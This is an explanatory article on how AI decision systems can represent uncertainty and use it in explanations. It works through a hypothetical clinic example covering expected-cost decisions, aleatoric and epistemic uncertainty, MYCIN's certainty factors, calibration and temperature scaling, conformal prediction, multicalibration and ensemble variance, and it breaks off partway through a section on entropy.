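# How AI systems can represent uncertainty and use it to explain their decisions

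## Why an explanation of a decision needs the system's uncertainty

An AI system that makes or supports decisions usually has to act on incomplete information. It uses data about a case, such as a medical scan or a loan application, to estimate how likely the possible outcomes are, and then takes or recommends an action. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why a system produced a particular output, often by identifying the parts of the data that mattered most. The system's uncertainty also affects its actions, so an account that omits it can be completely accurate and still fail to explain what the system did.

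In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system reads a patient's scan and records, estimates the probability that the patient has a certain disease, and either treats the patient or sends them home. It estimates a probability of 0.30 for both patient A and patient B. The clinic has assigned a loss to each kind of mistake, in units that cover both harm to the patient and money. Sending a sick patient home has a loss of 100, and treating a healthy one has a loss of 25. Correct choices have a loss of zero.

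To make a decision is to pick one of several possible actions before finding out which outcome will follow. The usual rule is to pick the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome of the action, weighted by its probability and added up:

- Send home: 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 0 = 30
- Treat: 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 25 = 17.5

So the system treats both patients, although each of them is probably healthy.

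If a doctor asks why the system treated patient A, the answer "the scan looked abnormal" may well be true, but the same scan could also have led the system to send A home. If the system had estimated the probability at 0.15, it would have sent A home, because the expected loss would have been 15, against 21.25 for treatment. It would also have sent A home if the probability had stayed at 0.30 but the loss from needless treatment had been 50 (30 against 35). To reconstruct or challenge the decision, the doctor needs to know what the system inferred from the scan, the probability it assigned to that inference, and the loss from each possible error. She also needs to know where the 0.30 came from.

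### Two ways to arrive at 0.30

A system that gives a patient a 0.30 chance of having a disease may have learned from thousands of patients with similar scans and records, three in ten of whom had it. Or it may have learned from hardly any such patients, which would make 0.30 little more than a guess. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the system learns, because similar cases turn out differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's own lack of knowledge, and the system could reduce it by learning more. A common sign of epistemic uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of several models trained for the same task. A doctor who sees only "0.30" cannot tell which kind of uncertainty she is dealing with. The difference matters because a lack of knowledge is a reason to look further or ask a colleague before acting, whereas more records of the same sort would not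 change a well-established three-in-ten chance.

The distinction between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing knowledge is less clear than the definitions suggest. Someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though people normally treat the result as purely random. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is clear only within a particular model of the situation.

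Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction that can be adapted to a clinic. Suppose every training record comes from an adult, and adult outcomes are fair coin flips. In children, a single hidden fact decides the outcome, and adult records carry no information about that fact. The uncertainty about a child then stays at one bit, that of a fair coin toss, however many adult records the system takes in, while one child's record removes it entirely. This uncertainty is epistemic because anyone who knew the hidden fact would have none. The system should therefore tell the doctor what kind of data is missing, as well as that it has seen too little.

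There remains the matter of how to measure uncertainty at all. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that researchers have attached several different mathematical quantities to each of the two words, and they argue for starting from the decision instead. Let p be the system's belief about an unknown outcome z, and let ℓ(a, z) be the cost of action a when z is the truth. The uncertainty in p is then the expected cost of the best action available under that belief:

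h(p) = the minimum, over all actions a, of the average of ℓ(a, z) under p

If the action is a numerical guess and the loss is its squared error, this measure equals the variance, and other losses give other familiar measures of uncertainty. For patients A and B it is 17.5. In this clinic it peaks at 20, when the probability of disease is 0.20 and the two actions have the same expected loss. At a probability of 0.50, which most people would call maximum uncertainty, it is only 12.5, because treatment is clearly the better choice. Someone who is told how unsure the system was, but not how bad each mistake would be, will misjudge how much the uncertainty mattered.

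### Why this action rather than another

People who ask why something happened rarely want to know all of its causes. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is just as much a reason to do that.

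The explanation "The scan looked abnormal" has the same weakness. It partly explains why the system treated patient A rather than sending A home, but not why it chose treatment over a second test, since an abnormal scan is also a reason to test. Explaining that choice requires knowing how unsure the system was and whether a test could have resolved the uncertainty at an acceptable cost.

Miller's review also found that citing probabilities in an explanation works less well than citing causes, and that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation. But the doctor is asking about the system's action, and the probability is one of the causes of that action, even though "three in ten patients like this have the disease" does not explain why A is ill, if A is ill. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a similar account of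 human action. As *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* summarises it, an agent's reason for doing something is a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind, and the pair causes the action. In the clinic, the costs correspond to the attitude and the probability to the belief. Miller's finding still matters for presentation, because a bare 0.30 will satisfy few people, so it should come with its source.

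### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Davidson also held that a person can have many reasons for an action and yet act on only one of them, a point central to his view according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. AI systems raise the same problem. Suppose the clinic's system had arrived at 0.30 for patient A mostly because the image came from a scanner that the clinic reserves for its sicker patients. "The scan looked abnormal" would still be a sensible reason for treatment that doctors would accept, but it would not have produced the decision.

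Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and mistakes it for the real basis of the prediction. The judge cannot catch the error by reading more carefully. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it, so checking it requires experiments on the model.

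Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

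### MYCIN

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. It used several hundred if-then rules from medical experts, who kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers therefore attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Under one rule, if an organism was round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), it was *Neisseria* with a certainty factor of 0.8. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the program combined them as x + y(1 − x), so two factors of 0.4 gave 0.64.

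The explanations began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the group's history, says that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command to display the rule the program was currently using. Randall Davis later turned it into WHY and added HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, then the three facts it has already established, and then the rule that if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction and shows the grounds for a fact. For one fact in the list,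 MYCIN cites a rule and its certainty factors. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so", with the number of the question.

The program took these answers from a record of the rules it had run, so they faithfully described the steps they covered. A doctor could also see how a belief had built up. In one printed case, successive rules raised the certainty that the organism was *E. coli* to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. In the group's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

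MYCIN could not explain why its rules held. For example, it had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* pointed out that this reason appeared nowhere in the program. MYCIN also could not explain why it asked one question before another, which was often just because someone had typed in the rules in that order.

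Its account of uncertainty had a deeper fault, which the group acknowledged in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Most certainty factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw a high factor could not tell whether it meant that an organism was likely or that it was dangerous to miss, and no command would separate the two. The clinic would have the same trouble if it combined 0.30, 100 and 25 into one figure and kept only that figure. The experts also had no way to record doubt about a factor itself. A 0.2 could mean a weak link that had been measured fairly precisely or a link that the expert was only 20% sure existed, so the format blurred a distinction close to the one between chance and ignorance. *From Certainty Factors to Belief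 Networks*, by Heckerman and Shortliffe, later set out the method's limits and recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) makes the general argument for telling people about a model's uncertainty. It observes that researchers had mostly equated transparency with explaining a model's behaviour. But someone who understands why a model gave an output may still be unable to tell whether the output is wrong, or whether the model lacked the knowledge for the task. The paper therefore proposes uncertainty as a second form of transparency that complements explanation.

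One example is a tool for diagnosing breast cancer. If its training data include few young patients, high epistemic uncertainty on those patients would alert the developers to the gap. A doctor could also rely on the tool less when its uncertainty is high. If the hospital counts a missed cancer as 100 times worse than a false alarm, the expected-cost rule uses that weighting to turn the tool's probability of cancer into a diagnosis. That probability is then part of the explanation for why the tool reported cancer.

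In that last use, uncertainty is part of the explanation, which is a stronger role than "complements" suggests. One can explain a bare prediction and report its uncertainty separately, but the decision to treat patient A is calculated partly from the probability, so an explanation that omits the probability is incomplete.

Including a number in an explanation doesn't help, though, if the number didn't affect the action. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases through MYCIN after rounding its certainty factors to coarser and coarser scales. With only 0, 0.5 and 1 left on the positive side, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended therapy stayed the same in seven. They thought this was probably because a single drug covers many organisms. A doctor who took "0.8" as the reason for a prescription would often have been wrong about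 what decided the drug, even though the number correctly reported the program's belief. We can check whether uncertainty affects any system's actions by changing the uncertainty and seeing whether the actions change too.

People can also disregard a good uncertainty estimate. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool that attaches 95% intervals to its predictions of cancer stage. For many healthy patients, the intervals are wide enough to include early cancer, so doctors might override the tool every time. An interval covering the middle half of the distribution might suit them better, but the clinic would have to test it with doctors to find out.

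The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. A participant in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) remarked that a model ought to be less certain about rare diseases than about common ones, but that this is hard to measure in practice. Bhatt and colleagues accept that a model with bad uncertainty estimates gives people false information and cannot count as transparent. They describe a system that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates that its chance of being wrong is above 0.05. An overconfident system will act on predictions it should have passed on, while an underconfident one will take up the doctor's time with cases it had right. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens, guards against both problems. About three in ten of the patients to whom the clinic's system assigns 0.30 should turn out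 to have the disease, and the clinic can check this against its records.

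## Producing probabilities that match outcomes

To check its system's probabilities, the clinic needs records that were not used in training, from patients whose outcomes it knows. A model fits its training cases better than new ones, so its probabilities look more reliable on the training cases than they will be in use. Builders therefore set some records aside before training. They use one batch to correct the probabilities and a separate batch to measure how well the corrected probabilities match outcomes.

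### Measuring calibration

Written as a formula, perfect calibration means that for every score r:

P(sick | score = r) = r

Nobody can test this directly with a finite set of records, because a score can take any value between 0 and 1 and few patients will have exactly the same one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the usual approximation:

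1. Score every held-out case.
2. Sort the cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. For each bin, calculate the average score and the share of cases that turned out positive.
4. Plot the share against the average score.

The plot is called a reliability diagram. If the system is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the outcome happened less often than the scores implied. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few patients.

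The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share positive in bin m − average score in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 1,000 held-out cases fall into two bins. The low bin has 800 cases, 80 of them positive, and an average score of 0.10, so its gap is zero. The high bin has 200 cases, 140 of them positive, and an average score of 0.90, so its gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, even though scores in the high bin are too high by 0.20 on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.20 here).

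The ECE has a more basic weakness. A system that gave every patient the clinic's overall disease rate would score a perfect zero, although it would tell a doctor nothing about who was ill. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.30 adds 0.49 to the sum of squared errors if sick and 0.09 if healthy. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that no model can have a lower expected Brier score than one that reports the true probabilities. Better calibration and better separation of sick patients from healthy ones both lower the score, so a builder also needs the reliability diagram to tell which of the two has gone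 wrong.

### Repairing overconfidence with temperature scaling

Neural networks were once fairly well calibrated. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that newer, larger ones were more accurate but much too confident. On CIFAR-100, a test in which a network sorts small images into 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a simple five-layer one. They argued that once a large network classifies almost every training case correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

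The repair that worked best was also the simplest. A network computes a raw number for each possible outcome, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

probability of outcome k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. With two outcomes, temperature scaling is equivalent to taking the T-th root of the odds. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 0.81, and a probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 0.25. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

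Dividing two numbers by the same positive number never changes which is larger, so in a two-outcome problem like the clinic's, the patients stay in the same order from least to most likely to be sick. With three or more outcomes, the outcomes within each case keep their order, so the network's top answer and its accuracy stay the same, but the order of the cases by their top probability can change. At T = 2, the top probability of a case with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 becomes 0.47, and that of a case with 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 becomes 0.42, so the first case now ranks above the second.

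Temperature scaling can change decisions even though it preserves the ranking of cases. In the clinic, treatment has the lower expected loss only above a probability of 0.20. A patient with a raw score of 0.10 would go home, but temperature scaling with T = 2 would raise the score to 0.25, and the patient would get treatment. An explanation of the treatment has to give the corrected figure, because the raw one would have sent the patient home.

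The builder chooses the temperature T that gives the highest average log probability to the actual outcomes of held-out cases. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that there is a single best value as long as the model gets at least one of these cases wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. The most likely reason for a perfect record is a small set of held-out cases, so the method can make overconfidence worse when the builder has little data. The builder can guard against this by requiring T to be at least 1.

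Temperature scaling can't correct every error, because it has only one parameter. With two outcomes, a probability of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever the temperature, so the method can't correct a system that rates every patient's risk too high. An older method, Platt scaling, can do this because it adds a constant to the logit as well as multiplying it. More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which combines all the logits, has so many parameters that it raised the ECE of the same 110-layer network to 25.49%. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes a model's top answer.

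Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Medical researchers still use versions of his test. Temperature scaling is now a standard option in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. Later theoretical work found that calibration does not simply worsen as models grow relative to their data, so the cause of overconfidence is less settled than it seemed in 2017. Language models raise further problems, including how far to trust the confidence they state in words.

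All these corrections depend on future cases resembling the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites experiments from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. A clinic that buys a new scanner should therefore check calibration again.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of possible answers, and the builder chooses how often the set must contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 500 held-out cases and a target of 90%, it works like this:

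1. For each held-out case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true outcome from 1. The result is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 500 results from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the permitted error rate. Here 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so it is the 451st. Call its value q.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

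If q were 0.75, the set would include every outcome with a probability of at least 0.25. A patient with a score of 0.30 would get the set {sick, healthy}, and a patient with a score of 0.10 would get {healthy}.

The method assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that the cases, including the new one, would be equally probable in any order. The new patient's result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions. The set contains the truth if the result falls in the lowest 451, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large, unhelpful sets. But the argument fails if the clinic starts to receive sicker patients after collecting the 500 cases.

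The 90% is an average in two ways. It averages over the held-out cases the builder happened to collect. With 1,000 of them, the true rate for a particular system usually lies between 88% and 92%. It also averages over patients, which matters more to a doctor. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, the method is still right exactly 90% of the time. When the builder knows the groups in advance, they can fix this by using a separate q for each group.

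A set is also less useful than a probability for choosing between two actions. Given a probability of 0.30, the doctor can work out that treatment has the lower expected loss, but she can't work this out from the set {sick, healthy}. Sets help more when there are many possible diagnoses and the doctor wants to know which ones she can stop considering.

### The same score in two hospitals

Suppose the clinic looks up 200 past patients with a score of 0.30 and finds that 60 of them, or 30%, were sick. The score is calibrated for these patients as a group, but they came from two hospitals with very different rates of disease.

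| Patients with a score of 0.30 | Number | Sick | Share sick | Cost per patient if treated | Cost per patient if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk hospital | 120 | 18 | 15% | 21.25 | 15 |
| Higher-risk hospital | 80 | 42 | 52.5% | 11.875 | 52.5 |
| Both together | 200 | 60 | 30% | 17.5 | 30 |

Treatment is right only when a patient's actual risk is above 0.20, so the clinic should treat patients with a score of 0.30 if they come from the higher-risk hospital, but not if they come from the lower-risk one. Treating all 200 patients costs 17.5 per patient. Treating only those from the higher-risk hospital lowers this to 13.75. The total is then 2,750, made up of 100 for each of the 18 sick patients sent home and 25 for each of the 38 healthy patients treated.

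The calibration check missed this because the errors cancel. A score of 0.30 predicts 36 sick patients among the 120, which is 18 too many, and 24 among the 80, which is 18 too few. No correction that uses only the score, such as temperature scaling, can fix this, because all 200 patients have the same score. Giving each patient the rate of their own hospital instead would also be perfectly calibrated on these records, but it would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.176.

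If patient A came from the lower-risk hospital, "the system treated A because patients like A have a three-in-ten chance of being sick" would faithfully describe what the system did, and the three-in-ten estimate would match past outcomes. It would still be a bad reason for treating A, because "patients like A" included 80 people from a hospital that A had never visited.

### Which group should count

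Using the narrower group saves money here, but the clinic knows many other things about A besides the hospital, and each further fact it uses leaves fewer people in the group. The rate from 120 patients is already uncertain, since a simple 95% interval around 15% runs from about 9% to 21%, just past the treatment threshold. If the clinic split those patients into ten age bands, it would have about a dozen in each, too few to usefully estimate a rate near 15%.

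Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the reference class problem to challenge a common argument about fairness, that a risk score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for everyone. Her hypothetical example is Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by the two combined, but those facts don't determine which percentage to apply to Emily.

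Hu adds that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can form a group of the people it got wrong. The 60 sick patients among the clinic's 200 are such a group, with a score of 0.30 and a disease rate of 100%. This part of her argument has less practical force than the Emily example, because nobody could have picked out those 60 beforehand, while the Emily example uses only facts that anyone could look up before making a decision.

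Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, asks whether one person's risk is a meaningful idea. To estimate the chance that Sam will die in the next 12 months, one might use the death rate among people of the same age and sex with the same smoking habits. Sam's risk then depends on which characteristics one chose, and the method ignores everything else one knows about him. Adding more characteristics shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left. The rate could settle at a stable figure as characteristics are added, which Dawid calls "deep" risk, but he sees no reason to expect this and little evidence for it.

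Several groups may each seem a reasonable basis for estimating the same probability, which leaves a choice between them. Dawid describes a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate Karl's risk of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes one exam or student from another can defend either estimate, but the two will usually differ because they use different information. Once that person learns that Karl is unusually bright, the other students' failure rate is no longer a good guide to his risk of failing.

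Dawid also tries the reverse approach, starting with a probability for each individual and requiring these probabilities to match the frequencies in groups. The resulting values are essentially unique, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually no one can compute them. He concludes that individual risk remains deeply problematic as a concept but is useful in practice for people who know its pitfalls. On his view, two probabilities can both be correct for patient A: 0.30 given only the scan and records, and 0.15 given the hospital as well. An explanation that reports either number should therefore specify the information used to produce it and the past patients it was checked against.

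### Why records cannot confirm an individual probability

The clinic could never confirm from its records that a system gave each patient the right probability. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a one-in-two chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world each day's true probability is 0 or 1, yet the two worlds' weather records look the same. As Zhao and Ermon (2021) explain in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, estimating a probability from frequencies takes many identical cases, and no two patients are identical.

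Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a version of this for numerical outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure. Their result covers any forecaster that always gives the same forecast for the same input, when no input ever repeats exactly. Suppose a test uses the forecaster and a finite set of records to decide whether the forecaster is calibrated for individuals. If the forecaster ever passes, there is another possible world in which it is badly wrong about individuals and passes at least as often. No training method can therefore guarantee individual calibration, since such a guarantee would itself work as a test.

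Prediction intervals have the same limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 points, with 95% confidence. If the 95% is an average across patients, the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25. Guaranteeing 95% for each patient, without assumptions about how outcomes depend on patients' characteristics, would require intervals that are infinitely long on average. This is because finite data can't rule out that a patient's outcome will differ sharply from those of very similar patients.

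Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to give everyone a 99.5% interval. Even if all the errors, 0.5% of the population, fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. They prove that no method can do substantially better, so the intervals must be very wide. The requirement is easier to meet if it covers only certain kinds of subgroup, such as patients who are similar to one another. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) is part of continuing work on guarantees stronger than average coverage within these limits.

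Under these theorems, a builder can still estimate probabilities by counting outcomes if the same input recurs many times, as it might in a system that uses only a few yes-or-no facts. A builder can also assume that similar patients have similar risks, but this assumption is hard to verify and helps less as the number of recorded characteristics grows.

### Random forecasts and insurance

Zhao and colleagues respond to their theorem by letting the forecast vary at random. For example, a system might forecast a patient's median fall in blood pressure, which the actual fall should exceed half the time. A fixed forecast might be too low for every young patient, but a randomised forecaster draws a new figure each time, so its figure for each patient is too low about as often as too high. On a set of crime data, forecasters trained this way had lower calibration error for protected groups, even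 though the training had not specified those groups.

The paper concedes that this is a weaker kind of calibration. Averaging several draws removes it, and for most tasks a useless random forecaster can achieve it, so the training must also reward forecasts that stay close to the truth. It is also a poor basis for explaining decisions. A doctor who ran the system twice on the same patient could get two different forecasts, and if they led to different actions, an honest explanation of either action would have to include the random draw.

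Zhao and Ermon propose instead to insure the person who relies on the forecast. In the clinic, treating patient A costs 25 if A is healthy and nothing if A is sick. Suppose the company that supplies the system agrees to pay the clinic 7.5 if A turns out to be healthy, and the clinic agrees to pay the company 17.5 if A turns out to be sick. This is a fair bet if the probability that A is sick is 0.30. The clinic's total cost is now 17.5 whether A is healthy or sick, which is the expected cost it had calculated, even if 0.30 was wrong for A. The company will lose some of these bets, but Zhao and Ermon give it a way to adjust its forecasts so that its average loss shrinks towards zero, even against customers who try to exploit it. They demonstrate this with airlines that insure passengers against delays. Such insurance suits medicine less well, because part of the clinic's 25 is harm to the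 patient, which a payment to the clinic does not undo.

### Calibration over many groups

Another approach, multicalibration, keeps ordinary probabilities but checks them in far more groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The builder lists many groups, which may overlap, such as women, patients over 60 and patients from a given hospital. The method then finds a group whose average prediction differs from the actual rate, corrects that group's predictions, and repeats until no large gap remains.

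Roth and colleagues give an exact formula for the benefit of the simplest correction, which adds the same amount to every prediction in a group. The Brier score falls by the group's share of the population multiplied by the square of the gap between the group's average prediction and its actual outcome rate. For the clinic's 200 patients, lowering the prediction for the lower-risk hospital from 0.30 to 0.15 reduces the Brier score by 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Raising the prediction for the higher-risk hospital from 0.30 to 0.525 reduces the Brier score by 0.4 × 0.225² = 0.02025. Together these reductions account for the whole fall from 0.21 to about 0.176.

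Multicalibration needs only modestly more data as the number of groups grows, and Roth and colleagues report that it has improved individual predictions in several medical applications. It would have detected the clinic's problem if someone had included the hospitals in the list of groups. It does not determine which probability is right for a particular patient, since two models can pass the check on every listed group and still disagree about many individuals. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but she denies that it makes equal scores mean the same thing for different people, because any imperfect model will still be miscalibrated for some unlisted group.

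### Reconciling two models that disagree

When two models give a patient different probabilities, the disagreement itself shows where to look for an error. Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile. The builder chooses ε, the smallest difference that counts as a disagreement, and α, the share of people for whom disagreement is tolerable. The procedure then repeats these steps on data that neither model saw in training:

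1. Find everyone for whom the two models differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the population.
2. Divide these people into those for whom model 1 gives the higher probability and those for whom model 2 does.
3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the actual rate. The models differ by more than ε on average, so at least one of them must be off by more than half of that.
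4. Take the model and group with the largest error, weighted by the size of the group, and shift that model's predictions for the group to match the actual rate.

Suppose model 1 predicts 0.30 for all 200 patients. Model 2 also uses the patient's hospital, and predicts 0.525 for the 80 patients at the higher-risk hospital and 0.15 for the other 120. If ε is 0.10, the two predictions differ by more than ε for every patient. The largest weighted error is in model 1's predictions for the higher-risk hospital, so the procedure first raises those to 0.525. In the next round it lowers model 1's other predictions to 0.15, and the two models' predictions then match.

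Each correction lowers the Brier score of the model it changes by at least αε²/16, and the score can't go below zero, so the process must end. If two people accept the same data and their models disagree widely, they can therefore improve at least one of the models. Roth and colleagues note that this guarantees agreement but not truth. If both models had ignored the hospital, they would have agreed on 0.30 from the start and the procedure would have found nothing to correct.

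Getting two models to agree can also take a lot of data. A number of cases proportional to 1/(α³ε²) is enough, leaving out constants and logarithms. That expression equals 100,000 when α and ε are both 0.1, and ten billion when both are 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and a real pair of models may need far fewer cases, but a single clinic could not count on very close agreement.

The same paper describes a "contestable" model, which lets people challenge predictions by naming a group. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model changes. Otherwise the challenge fails. If a doctor at the higher-risk hospital noticed that about half of her patients with a score of 0.30 were sick, she could use a challenge to correct the model without knowing how it worked.

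The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss one of them, a man called Kasey, who takes no comfort from the models' agreement about almost everyone else. They reply that such people are rare enough for an institution to spend more on each of them. It could send Kasey's case to a panel of experts or, if he clearly prefers one outcome, use whichever prediction favours him. In the clinic, it is often unclear which prediction favours a patient, because needless treatment and missed disease both do harm. A doctor would then have to decide, and she should see both probabilities.

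## Separating lack of knowledge from chance

Patients A and B have the same estimate, 0.30, so the system needs another measurement to separate chance from ignorance. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, imagines a computer program that prints either 1 or 0, which may be the 10,000th binary digit of pi or a random bit. Someone who cannot see how the program works has the same reason to give 1 a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Running the program again could show which it is, because the digit of pi would stay the same and the random bit might change. A clinic cannot repeat a patient's outcome in this way, so builders usually train several models and compare their predictions instead.

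### Building an ensemble

A neural network makes predictions with a large set of numbers called weights, which start at random values and change during training. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same records, each with different starting weights and a different order of cases. For each new patient, the system averages the probabilities from all the networks.

Suppose the records include thousands of patients like A, three in ten of whom were sick. A network that gave these patients a probability far from 0.30 would have a high training loss, so training pushes every network towards 0.30 whatever its starting weights. If the records include hardly any patients like B, predictions for such patients barely affect the training loss, so the networks' predictions can still differ because of their random starting weights. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the records had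 too few similar patients to determine the probability. Chance alone does not cause disagreement, because the networks can all learn to predict 0.30 for patients like A even if none can predict which of them are sick.

### Splitting the variance

The clinic's system has five models. For patient A, all five give 0.30. For patient B, they give 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, which also average 0.30. If a sick patient counts as 1 and a healthy one as 0, an outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). At 0.30 this is 0.21, and it is the same for both patients because it depends only on the average. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits it in two:

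p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + average of (p_i − p̄)²

Here p_i is the probability from model i and p̄ is the average over the models. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance that each model attributes to chance, averaged over the models, so researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The average of (p_i − p̄)² measures how far the models are from one another, and researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty. For patient B:

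- Aleatoric: (3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.24) / 5 = 0.15
- Epistemic: (3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.09) / 5 = 0.06

For patient A, all the models give the same estimate, so the whole 0.21 is aleatoric. The system can then explain A's result this way: "The estimate is 0.30, and all five models give that value. The outcome is uncertain because similar patients turn out differently." For B, it can report: "The estimate is 0.30, but the models' estimates differ, and those differences account for 29% of the variance." A doctor may find the standard deviation more meaningful. The models' estimates for B typically lie about 0.24 (the square root of 0.06) from their average, which is a lot for an estimate of 0.30.

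### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

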